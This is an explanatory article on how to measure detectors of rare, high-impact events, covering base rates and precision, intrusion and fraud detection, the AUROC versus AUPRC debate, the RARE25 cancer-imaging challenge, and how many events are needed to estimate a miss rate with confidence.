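# How reliably AI systems detect rare, high-impact events

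## Rare events, detectors and base rates

A detector is a program that checks a stream of cases and flags those that seem to be of a particular kind. Hospitals use detectors to find early cancers and the first signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Banks run them on payments to find fraud, airports run them on luggage scans to find weapons, and network operators run them on traffic to find intruders. AI companies run them on conversations with their own chatbots. In most of these settings, the target is rare and missing it has serious consequences, which makes a good detector hard to build and its quality hard to measure.

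Most such programs work in roughly the same way. A model, usually trained on past cases whose true status was known, scores each new case, such as a mammogram, a card payment or a minute of network traffic. A higher score means the model rates the case as more likely to be the kind being sought. The operator chooses a threshold beforehand, and any score above it sets off an alarm. A radiologist may then look at the scan again, or a bank may hold the payment. A lower threshold catches more of the real cases but also causes more false alarms.

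An event, or positive, is a case of what the detector is meant to find. It does not have to happen at a particular moment; a tumour on a scan counts. Every other case is a negative. The prevalence, or base rate, is the share of all cases that are events. An alarm on an event is a true positive, and an alarm on a negative is a false positive, or false alarm. An event with no alarm is a false negative, or miss, and a negative with no alarm is a true negative.

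### A worked example

Take an invented detector that receives 100,000 cases a day, of which one is an event. It flags 90% of events and 0.1% of negatives. Ten days of operation give whole numbers:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Negatives | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | about 1,009 | about 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of real events that the detector flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-events that the detector flags, here 0.1%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are real events, here 9 of 1,009, or about 0.9%. Staff therefore face about 100 false alarms a day and check roughly 112 alarms for every event they find.

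All of these figures describe one detector at one threshold, but the choice of figure can make it look excellent or hopeless. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, collected published formulas for the "false alarm rate" and found several that contradict one another. Some divide false alarms by all negatives, some divide false alarms by all alarms, and a few divide misses by all events. For the detector in the table, these three formulas give 0.1%, 99.1% and 10%.

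Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is misleading here. If the detector were switched off and never raised an alarm, it would be wrong about one case in 100,000, so its accuracy would be 99.999%. The working detector, with its thousand false alarms in ten days, is only 99.9% accurate. Google's machine learning course gives a milder example, in which 1% of cases are positive and a model that always answers "negative" scores 99%. Weiss reports in *Mining with Rarity* (2004), a survey of the problems that rarity causes for learning programs, that practitioners often see something very similar. When one class is extremely scarce, the trained classifier may have no rule for predicting it, and its recall for that class is then zero.

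### Bayes' rule for precision

The counts in the table follow from three rates, and the same reasoning gives a general formula. Out of N cases, N × prevalence are events, and the detector flags a share of them equal to its recall. The other N × (1 − prevalence) cases are negatives, and the detector flags a share of those equal to its false-positive rate. Precision is the flagged events divided by everything flagged. N cancels, which leaves:

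precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given an event into the probability of an event given an alarm. In the example, the term for real events is 0.9 × 0.00001, or 0.000009. The term for false alarms is 0.001 × 0.99999, or about 0.001, which is about 110 times as large. Dividing 0.000009 by the sum of the two terms gives 0.0089, or about 0.9%, as before.

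Because false alarms far outnumber true detections, lowering the false-positive rate improves precision much more than raising recall does. Perfect recall would raise precision from 0.89% to 0.99%, while a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate, with recall unchanged, would raise it to about 8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could produce only one false alarm in about 111,000 negatives.

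An alarm is still informative. It raises the probability that a given case is an event from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112, a nearly 900-fold increase. The probability remains small because it was so low to begin with. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the quality of the detector while ignoring that starting probability.

Precision therefore depends on the prevalence of events as well as on the detector. Erbacher mentions a data set for testing intrusion detectors in which 40% of the cases are attacks. On data with that prevalence, the detector in the example would have a precision of 99.8%, and its owner could learn almost nothing from that figure about the hundred false alarms to expect in daily use. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on prevalence, so they can carry over from a test to real use, but only if the events and negatives in the test resemble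 the real ones.

The prevalence may also be uncertain, because people often have to estimate it with a detector. In a post on ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations, OpenAI says that conversations that raise safety concerns, such as signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, are extremely rare, and warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. In the example above, counting every alarm as an event would give about 101 events a day instead of one. If the false-positive rate then rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, the count would nearly double, even if the number of events stayed the same.

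### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies Bayes' rule to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. It begins with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson writes that this result often surprises people, including him.

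He then imagined a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Each day it might write a million log records and suffer one or two attempted intrusions. He estimated from earlier work on the traces intrusions leave that each would affect about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 cases a day, two of them intrusions. The invented detector above works under nearly the same conditions, but with one event a day. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms.

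If the detector catches every intrusion but has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%. At that point, Axelsson wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Cutting the false-positive rate to 1 in 100,000 raises precision by more than sixty points, to 66%. At that lower rate, catching only 70% of intrusions reduces precision by just eight points, to 58%. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions, and that under his assumptions the false-positive rate has to be below 1 in 100,000.

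The formula is not in dispute, but Axelsson acknowledges that his inputs are guesses. He had no measured rate of intrusions. He also found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he relied on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and other plants, which suggested that most of them stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. The number of false alarms also depends on his choice to treat ten log records as one case. A program that scored each record separately, with the same false-positive rate, would produce ten times as many false alarms from the same day's logs.

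Axelsson compared his requirement with the test results then available, which were mixed. Anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors came close to the requirement. They included the best of the signature detectors, which look for signs of known attacks, in an evaluation for DARPA, the American military research agency. But that evaluation used simulated traffic, and export restrictions kept Axelsson from examining the data. He left open whether intrusion detectors could meet the requirement in real use.

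Two decades later Erbacher returned to the question and found little progress. In the best case, false positives had fallen about tenfold, but the volume of data had grown by more than that. Erbacher considers a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour (a packet is the small unit in which networks send data). A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of the packets raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst can examine twelve alarms an hour, checking them all would take about 37,000 analysts working at once. No organisation would run such a system, and Erbacher also assumes that a person examines every flagged packet separately. Software might merge duplicate alarms, and analysts might dismiss most of the rest at a glance, though Erbacher objects that nobody has validated the claim about quick dismissal. The calculation is a strong case against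 scoring packets one by one and sending every alarm to a person, but a weaker one against detectors that score whole sessions, where Erbacher also thinks the problem is less severe.

### Three senses of "rare"

So far, "rare" has meant a low share of cases. People also use the word for a low absolute number of events, and for events that do not appear in past data. These conditions often occur together, but they cause different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

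*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, built from the central bank's published figures. Pix carried 5.94 billion transfers a month in 2025, and the official refund mechanism accepted 0.0056% of them as fraud, about one in 18,000. That is some 330,000 accepted frauds a month, so examples of fraud are plentiful. The difficulty is the billions of honest transfers, which would generate nearly six million false alarms a month at the invented detector's false-positive rate of 0.1%. Collecting more data does not help with this, since each month brings as many new honest transfers as the last.

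Weiss gives an example of a low count: a collection of 937 satellite images, of which 41 show oil slicks. That share, 4.4%, is nearly 800 times that of accepted fraud on Pix, and false alarms are a minor problem. A detector that wrongly flagged one clean image in a hundred would add only nine images to review. The harder problem is the shortage of examples. A program has to learn every way a slick can look from 41 images, minus any that the developers set aside for testing. More data does help here, because a collection a hundred times as large, with the same share of slicks, would contain 4,100 of them.

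Collecting more past data does not help with kinds of events that are absent from it. In the DARPA evaluation that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply when the testers used attacks unknown to the detectors. False alarms did not rise, but Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. A new kind of attack may be common once it appears, with thousands arriving on the first day, but recall measured on old attacks is still a poor guide to recall on new ones.

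Classifying data sets only by their share of rare events hides these differences. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) sorts data sets into four levels of rarity and labels everything from 0 to 1% "extremely rare". That label covers both a prevalence of 1%, at which the invented detector would have a precision of 90%, and its actual prevalence of 0.001%, at which precision is 0.9%. The label also covers both ten events among a thousand cases and 100,000 events among ten million, although the first data set is almost too small to learn from.

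### Staff, time, computing and labels

The organisation around a detector sets further limits. Somebody has to examine the alarms, and *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system designed to raise a small, fixed number of alerts each day. *FAA Framework* (2025), on fraud investigations, lists alert fatigue among the analysts' main problems. At Erbacher's pace of twelve an hour, one person would need more than eight hours to examine the invented detector's 101 daily alarms. The number that staff can handle, called the alarm budget, therefore constrains the threshold. The time to act may also be short. A Brazilian bank can hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, and nobody can reverse the transfer once the money has moved. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods*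 (2020) notes that complex models can delay the approval of each payment. The labels, which record what each case turned out to be, often come late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in one real system only 1% of card blocks on defrauded accounts came within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, with a large majority inside a week to ten days. Other labels never come, and Zeimarani and colleagues point out that the Pix figures leave out unreported fraud.

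## Measures of performance when events are scarce

Researchers who build a detector often cannot know which threshold its users will choose, so many publish a single number that covers all thresholds, usually the area under a curve. This number makes detectors easy to rank, but when events are rare it can be nearly perfect even though almost every alarm is false.

### From a ranking to a number

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the score threshold is lowered from the top. If a model ranks ten cases by score and the three events among them come first, third and eighth, each event the threshold passes raises recall by a third, and each negative raises the false-positive rate by a seventh. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for random scores. It equals the share of event–negative pairs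 in which the event has the higher score. In this example, the three events outrank seven, six and two negatives, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71.

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at the same thresholds. The usual way to compute the area under it, the AUPRC, is to average the precision at each event's place in the ranking. In the ten cases those precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/8, which average 0.68. Random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, here 0.3, so this baseline falls as events get rarer. Precision at a fixed recall is a single point on the curve. To catch all three events, the threshold must be low enough to flag eight cases, so precision at 100% recall is 3/8, or 37.5%.

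Two other common measures need a threshold before anyone can compute them. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In counts, it is twice the true positives, divided by twice the true positives plus the false positives and the misses. True negatives do not enter into it. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four counts and measures the correlation between alarms and real events. With TP, TN, FP and FN for true and false positives and negatives, the formula is:

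MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 for a perfect detector, around 0 for random alarms and −1 for a detector that is always wrong.

### An AUROC of 0.999 with precision under 1%

The invented detector's recall of 90% and false-positive rate of 0.1% give only one point on its ROC curve, so estimating its AUROC requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. A common assumption is that the scores of events and the scores of negatives are each normally distributed, with the same standard deviation. A false-positive rate of 0.1% then puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average score for negatives, and a recall of 90% puts it 1.28 below the average score for events. The two averages are therefore 4.37 standard deviations apart.

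A randomly chosen event's score minus a randomly chosen negative's score is also normally distributed, with a mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which equals the share of a standard normal distribution below 4.37/√2, or 3.09. The AUROC is therefore 0.999, while precision is still 0.9%.

Both figures are correct. An AUROC of 0.999 means that, on average, 0.1% of negatives score higher than an event. With 99,999 negatives a day, that is about 100 negatives ranked above the event. If we don't assume that scores are normally distributed, the same operating point is compatible with any AUROC from about 0.90 to 0.9999, and precision at that point would be 0.9% whatever the AUROC.

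In the next table, the detector, its normal scores and its threshold stay the same, and only the share of events in the test data changes.

| Measure | 50% events | 1% events | 0.001% events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AUROC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AUPRC | 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Precision at 90% recall | 99.9% | 90% | 0.9% |
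| F1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| MCC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

AUROC stays the same as events become rarer because it depends only on recall and the false-positive rate. Measures that involve precision all change, but at different speeds. MCC barely changes as the share of events falls from 50% to 1%, then drops sharply below 1%.

The AUPRC of 0.48 in the last column is much higher than the precision of 0.9% because it is an average of precision over all thresholds, including very strict ones. At the threshold that catches only half of the events, this detector would raise about 0.6 false alarms a day and have a precision of 45%. An operator who needs 90% recall can't use a threshold that strict.

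### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots can mislead readers when negatives far outnumber events. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 events and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, drawing scores from the same distributions each time. At the threshold that caught half of the events, the classifier flagged 16% of the negatives, which produced 160 false alarms on the balanced data and 1,600 on the imbalanced data. Precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. The ROC curve was the same for both datasets, but the precision-recall curve was much lower for the imbalanced data.

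They also simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC, 0.8. The one that put more events at the very top of its ranking had a higher AUPRC. Real programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, which code for short regulatory molecules, showed a similar pattern. On data from a worm, with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a much lower AUROC, 0.772, but about twice the AUPRC, 0.106. A laboratory with the budget to check only the top candidates would have done better with MiRFinder.

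An ROC curve alone does not show how many alarms will be false, and two detectors with equal AUROCs can differ greatly among the highest-ranked cases, which are the ones that trigger alarms. But Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that the curve contains everything needed to calculate precision except the prevalence. In their simulations, the same point on an ROC curve gave a precision of 87% with nine negatives per event and 39% with 99. Both figures can be calculated from that point and the prevalence using Bayes' rule. A precision-recall curve reflects the prevalence in the test data, so it predicts precision in use only if the prevalence there is the same.

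Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) also defend AUROC in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, finding "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They object that AUPRC mixes ranking quality with prevalence and ignores true negatives, which matter in medicine because they are the healthy people whom a model spares from treatment. They criticise F1 more strongly, as the only one of the 32 measures they reviewed that fails both of their main tests. It can reward wrong probabilities over correct ones, and it does not properly account for the consequences of each kind of error. In their worked example, however, 49% of the ovarian tumours were malignant. AUROC and AUPRC are nearly equal on such data, at 0.91 and 0.89, so the example cannot show how the measures behave when events are rare.

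Adding negatives also leaves AUROC unchanged only if they resemble the existing ones. When Richardson and colleagues enlarged a data set with copies of its lowest-scoring negative, AUROC rose and AUPRC did not change. They regard the rise as correct, since the average negative had become easier to dismiss. But a developer could add a million obviously harmless cases to a test set and publish a higher AUROC, while an operator would still get just as many false alarms from the difficult negatives.

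Dividing AUPRC by the prevalence does not make results comparable across datasets with different prevalences. The ratio shows how many times better than random a detector is. In *CODE-II* (2025), which presents a large collection of heart recordings, an AUPRC of 0.60 at 5% prevalence counts as 12 times better than random. Richardson and colleagues tested this correction and found that the result still depended on prevalence, by an amount that differed between classifiers. For the detector in the table, the ratio would rise from about 2 on the balanced data to 96 at 1% prevalence and 48,000 at 0.001%, although the detector itself does not change.

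### What AUPRC gives more weight to

Many researchers assume that AUPRC is a better measure than AUROC under class imbalance. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched over 1.5 million papers, partly with a language model, and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only works that do not make it. The work cited most often argues that the precision-recall curve can be more informative to inspect, but does not recommend using the area under it to choose between models. *VAE-Inf* (2026) still repeats the claim, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls AUROC potentially deceptive under severe imbalance. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC on narrower grounds. Its method has to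 limit the share of alarms that are false, and a low false-positive rate does not guarantee that.

McDermott and colleagues wrote the two areas in a form that makes the difference easy to see. Set the threshold at the score of each event in turn, note the false-positive rate (FPR) and the alarm rate, which is the share of all cases above the threshold, and average over the events:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

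AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (FPR / alarm rate)

Few cases lie above a high threshold, so the alarm rate there is small, and dividing by it makes AUPRC weight false positives near the top of the ranking more heavily. In the ranking of ten cases, the events in third and eighth place each sit just below a negative. Swapping either event with the negative above it adds one correct pair, which raises AUROC from 0.71 to 0.76. AUPRC rises from 0.68 to 0.79 if the third-place event is swapped, but only to 0.70 if the eighth-place event is. McDermott and colleagues proved that, in general, AUROC gains the same amount from every such correction, while AUPRC gains more from corrections higher up. Whether the extra weight at the top is useful depends on how people will use the detector, so rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC.

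They also warned that selecting models by AUPRC may improve detection mainly for the group with more events, because that group tends to fill the top of the ranking. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly shuffled the scores a little and kept the version with the highest AUPRC. Detection in the 5% group improved, but AUROC in the 1% group got worse. Selecting by AUROC improved detection in both groups. The corresponding proof assumes that predicted probabilities are exactly right for the lower-prevalence group and that its prevalence approaches zero. On four real data sets, the effect was mild but grew as the difference in prevalence increased. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences.

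Their practical advice is harder to apply to rare events. They recommend AUROC where misses are especially harmful, as in cancer screening, because users will then choose a low threshold and mistakes far down the ranking will matter. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are costly and only the best candidates go forward, as in choosing molecules for drug trials. Many rare-event detectors fit both descriptions. A missed intrusion can be very expensive, but staff may have time to review only the top 100 of 100,000 cases. Moving an intrusion from rank 5,000 to rank 500 raises AUROC but still produces no alarm. Moving another from rank 20 to rank 2 raises AUPRC considerably, although staff would have found it anyway. Neither metric measures recall within the top 100, which is what matters here.

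Richardson and colleagues suggest a compromise, which is to measure the area under only the part of the ROC curve with low false-positive rates. They set the limit at 10%, following practice in their field, antibody-binding prediction. On one of their data sets, a leading model beat a simple one by 0.02 in full AUROC and by 0.07 in this partial area. For the invented detector, however, a false-positive rate of 10% would mean 10,000 false alarms a day, so the limit would have to be about 0.1%. Van Calster and colleagues object to partial areas altogether, arguing that the tolerable false-positive rate depends on prevalence and recall.

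The choice of measure matters most when events are rare. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) compared AUROC, AUPRC, F1 and MCC at the event shares of ten standard benchmark settings. Where events made up between 10% and 28% of the data, all four measures moved closely together. Below 6% they diverged, and F1 and AUROC agreed least. Random predictions had an average AUROC of 0.5 at every share of events, but at the extremes a single run could reach about 0.75, because when the data contain only a few events, ranking a few of them highly by chance is enough. The paper deliberately names no best measure. In its rarest benchmark, events make up 0.19% of the data, which is 190 times the prevalence of the invented detector's cases, where the measures would probably differ more.

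### The RARE25 challenge

RARE25, a recent medical imaging competition, reported several of these measures side by side. Teams had to detect early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the lower oesophagus that chronic acid reflux can cause. The condition raises the risk of cancer, so patients have regular camera examinations, but well under 1% of them develop cancer in a year. Doctors therefore look at a great many harmless images for each one that shows neoplasia, the abnormal growth they want to treat early.

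*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results of a competition to detect neoplasia in medical images. The organisers released 3,095 training images from two Dutch hospitals, of which 158 showed neoplasia. Eleven teams from seven countries submitted final systems, which the organisers ran on a hidden test set from 12 centres. They ranked the teams by precision at 90% recall, and also computed AUROC and AUPRC.

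The hidden set held 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with neoplasia, so about 12% of it was positive. The organisers estimate that doctors meet 100 normal images for each one with neoplasia in routine examinations, so they resampled the set to match that ratio. In each of 1,000 rounds, they kept all the normal images and randomly drew about 232 with neoplasia. They then took the median result over the rounds.

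The winning team, IMSY from the German Cancer Research Center, combined 40 models. Its AUROC on the full test set was 0.920. Its precision at 90% recall was 0.320 on the full set and 0.035 at 100 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the false-positive rate, f, behind the lower figure. For each neoplasia image the system finds 0.9 on average and flags 100 × f normal images, so:

0.035 = 0.9 / (0.9 + 100 × f)

This gives f = 0.248, or about 25%. The same calculation for the full set, with about 7.2 normal images per neoplasia image, gives about 27%. The system therefore distinguished the two kinds of image almost equally well in both evaluations, and precision fell ninefold almost entirely because neoplasia images became scarcer. With 100 normal images per neoplasia image, a doctor would look at about 29 flagged images for each one with neoplasia, compared with about 101 if images were flagged at random.

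A reader could have worked out the low precision from the AUROC and the 100-to-1 ratio, but only with some effort and by assuming that the scores of the two classes are normally distributed with equal spread. Under that assumption, an AUROC of 0.920 implies a false-positive rate of 24% at 90% recall, close to the system's actual rate. The main danger is that people treat 0.920 as a grade of 92%.

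Changing the measure also changed the ranking. At 100 to 1, IMSY came first in precision at 90% recall in 60.0% of the rounds, and UT, a team from the University of Tokyo, in 30.0%. AUROC gave nearly the same split. By AUPRC, UT won 58.0% of the rounds, another team, MEDAI, won 40.2%, and IMSY won fewer than one in 200. On the full test set, however, IMSY had the highest AUPRC, 0.822. The systems and the normal images were the same in both comparisons. The order changed because, with neoplasia rarer, AUPRC depended more heavily on the few normal images with the highest scores. IMSY led in precision at 90% recall at both prevalences.

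The entry from a University of York team illustrates the limits of accuracy and F1. On the team's own validation data, the system had an accuracy of 97.25% and an F1 of 0.71, but it missed about a third of the neoplasia cases. The published rates correspond to 619 images, 32 of them with neoplasia. The system found 21 of the 32 and raised six false alarms. To find 29, it would have had to flag about 326 images, more than half of the set, and its precision would have dropped from 78% to 9%.

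Results from the teams' own data were often a poor guide to results elsewhere. UT had an average AUROC of 0.946 in cross-validation, in which a team repeatedly trains on part of its data and tests on the rest. On a separate development set, its AUROC fell to 0.771, and its precision at 90% recall was 0.011, barely above the 0.0099 that random flagging gives when negatives outnumber positives 100 to 1. Jaspers and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between hospitals and imaging conditions. But UT came second in the final test, with an AUROC within about 0.3% of the winner's, so the development set had understated how well it would do. Another team, Jmees-inc, reported 0.990 in cross-validation and much weaker results on the organisers' data. It suspected that some of its extra training images also appeared in the challenge data.

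The competition covers one disease and one make of camera, and the 100-to-1 ratio is an estimate. Within those limits, it is strong evidence that current systems produce many false alarms at high recall, since no team's precision exceeded 4% at that ratio. It is weaker evidence about which team was best, because IMSY lost to another team in 40% of the rounds, even though every round used the same normal images.

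### What a useful report states

Jaspers and colleagues conclude that evaluations should always include precision at a clinically required recall, with its uncertainty. AUROC is still useful for comparing rankings across data sets with similar negatives, and a full ROC curve lets readers calculate precision for the prevalence in their own setting.

An operator needs the recall and false-positive rate at the chosen threshold, the assumed prevalence, and the resulting number of alarms per day. Each measured rate should come with an uncertainty interval, because a recall of 90% could come from detecting 9 of 10 events or 900 of 1,000.

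## How many real events it takes to know the miss rate

A detector's long-run recall is the share of events it would catch if events of the same kind kept arriving indefinitely. Any test covers only a sample of such events, so luck can put the result of a short test well above or below the long-run recall. We can isolate this sampling error by assuming that every event eventually comes to light, including the ones the detector missed. In practice many misses are never discovered, which adds further error. Extra negatives don't help, because recall depends only on the events, and the invented detector meets just ten of them in ten days.

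### Exact and Wilson intervals

In *Automating the Expert Eye*, Rodriguez-Ramos (2026) tested a detector on 970 recordings from force spectroscopy, in which a fine tip pulls a single molecular complex apart while an instrument records the force. The detector looks for one particular sequence of unfolding, but most recordings contain noise or other patterns. Only 13 recordings in the test set showed the sequence. The detector flagged 12 of them, and Rodriguez-Ramos reports a recall of 92.31% without an uncertainty interval.

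The Clopper–Pearson interval, also known as the exact interval, supplies what is missing. Write p for the long-run recall. For 12 catches out of 13, the lower and upper ends of the 95% interval solve these two equations:

13 × p¹² × (1 − p) + p¹³ = 0.025

1 − p¹³ = 0.025

The left side of the first equation is the probability of catching at least 12 of 13 events. It equals 2.5% when the recall p is 64.0%, and it is smaller at any lower recall. The left side of the second equation is the probability of missing at least one event, which equals 2.5% when p is 99.8%. The test result is therefore compatible with any recall from 64.0% to 99.8%, which means a miss rate anywhere from about one event in 500 to more than one in three.

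The "95%" describes the method, meaning that if many people tested many detectors and computed an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. The exact method's intervals often contain it more than 95% of the time, but they are wider. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) notes that statisticians generally consider the exact method too conservative unless the sample is quite large.

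The Wilson interval is a common alternative. It contains every p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p itself:

|12/13 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / 13)

This gives 66.7% to 98.6%. The simpler Wald interval, which many textbooks teach first, instead uses a standard error calculated from the observed 12/13. Here it runs from 77.8% to an impossible 106.8%, and its lower limit is far too high. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) advises against the Wald interval for general use.

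| Events caught | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval | Time at one event a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55.5% to 99.7% | 59.6% to 98.2% | 10 days |
| 12 of 13 | 64.0% to 99.8% | 66.7% to 98.6% | 13 days |
| 90 of 100 | 82.4% to 95.1% | 82.6% to 94.5% | about 3 months |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.8% | 88.0% to 91.7% | about 2.7 years |

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) distinguishes exact intervals, which guarantee a minimum coverage, from approximate ones, which can be right on average and which some users prefer. Someone making a safety claim will probably want the guarantee. But the number of events matters much more than the choice of formula. The interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of that number, so halving the width takes about four times as many events.

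Rodriguez-Ramos had 128 events but used 115 to train the model and choose its settings, leaving 13 for the test. The test set held few events on purpose, to imitate a prevalence of 1.34%. Measuring recall doesn't require a realistic prevalence, since precision can be calculated afterwards with Bayes' rule. If the test had included 100 events and the detector had caught 92, the exact interval for recall would have been 84.8% to 96.5%, but only 28 events would have been left for training and choosing settings. The false-positive rate is known more precisely because the test included 957 negatives. The detector wrongly flagged 77 of them, which gives an interval of about 6% to 10%.

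### The zero-miss rule

A detector that has caught every event so far may still have a recall well below 100%. If its long-run recall is r and events are independent, the probability of catching n in a row is rⁿ. When that probability is 5% or less, a tester who has seen n catches and no miss can claim a recall above r with 95% confidence. The number of events needed is:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(r)

Showing a recall of 99% with 95% confidence takes 299 events without a miss, because ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) is about 298.1. At one event a day, that takes about ten months. Showing 90% takes 29 events, 95% takes 59, and 99.9% takes 2,995, or just over eight years. If a system detects n events without a miss, its miss rate is below roughly 3/n, also with 95% confidence.

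This claim is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is the risk of overstating the recall. A two-sided exact interval allows only 2.5% for that error, so it would take 368 events for its lower end to reach 99%.

Good detectors often fail this test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 299 events. Even with a true miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A tester can allow one miss instead, but then needs 473 events to support the same claim.

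A team has to set its test plan before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could start a new count of 299 events whenever a test fails and report only the test that succeeds. A detector with a recall of exactly 99% passes a single test about 5% of the time, but has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. Readers could not tell from the published result that the earlier tests had failed.

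### Comparing two detectors

Developers often want to know whether a new detector is better than the one it replaces. This usually takes more events than measuring either of them roughly. Take an old detector with a recall of 90% and a new one with 95%, each tested on its own independent events. The usual standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. If the recalls were equal, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time, and if they really are 90% and 95%, it should find the difference 80% of the time. The number of events per detector is then:

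n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.925 × 0.075) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05))² / 0.05² ≈ 435

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance, the first if both detectors had the average recall of 92.5% and the second at their actual recalls. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small improvements take far more events to confirm than large ones. Telling 90% recall from 91% would take about 13,500 events for each detector, or 37 years' worth in the running example.

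Using a separate sample of 435 events for each detector also takes 870 events in total. Running both detectors on the same events avoids that doubling and can reduce the number further, because only the events on which they disagree help to tell them apart. The comparison needs fewer events when fewer of those disagreements cancel out.

Suppose that both detectors miss 4% of the events, the old one alone misses another 6%, and the new one alone misses 1%. Their recalls are still 90% and 95%, but they disagree on only 7% of the events, most of which only the new detector catches. By the usual approximation, about 220 shared events are then enough for the test. If the two detectors missed events independently of each other, they would disagree on 14%, and the test would need about 437.

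Two detectors are likely to miss some of the same events. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discussed experiments with programs that separate teams had written for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are harder than others for any program. When misses overlap, fewer events are needed to compare two detectors, but each is a poor backup for the other. In the example with 220 events, 4% of events would escape both detectors, compared with 0.5% if their misses were independent.

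### Events that come in clusters

All of these counts assume independent events, but rare events often come in clusters. An intruder may open 30 suspicious sessions with the same tool, and a detector may catch or miss nearly all of them depending on whether it recognises that tool. Several images of one tumour or payments from one stolen card raise the same problem.

The within-incident correlation, ρ, measures how closely detection results for events in the same incident are related. It is 0 if catching one event makes catching the others no more likely, and 1 if the detector always catches or misses whole incidents. With m events in each incident, the variance of the measured recall is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times what it would be for independent events. The 1 comes from each event's own variance, and the (m − 1) × ρ comes from its correlation with the other m − 1 events in its incident.

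For 300 events from ten incidents of 30 each, with ρ = 0.5, the equivalent number of independent events is:

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) = 300 / 15.5 ≈ 19

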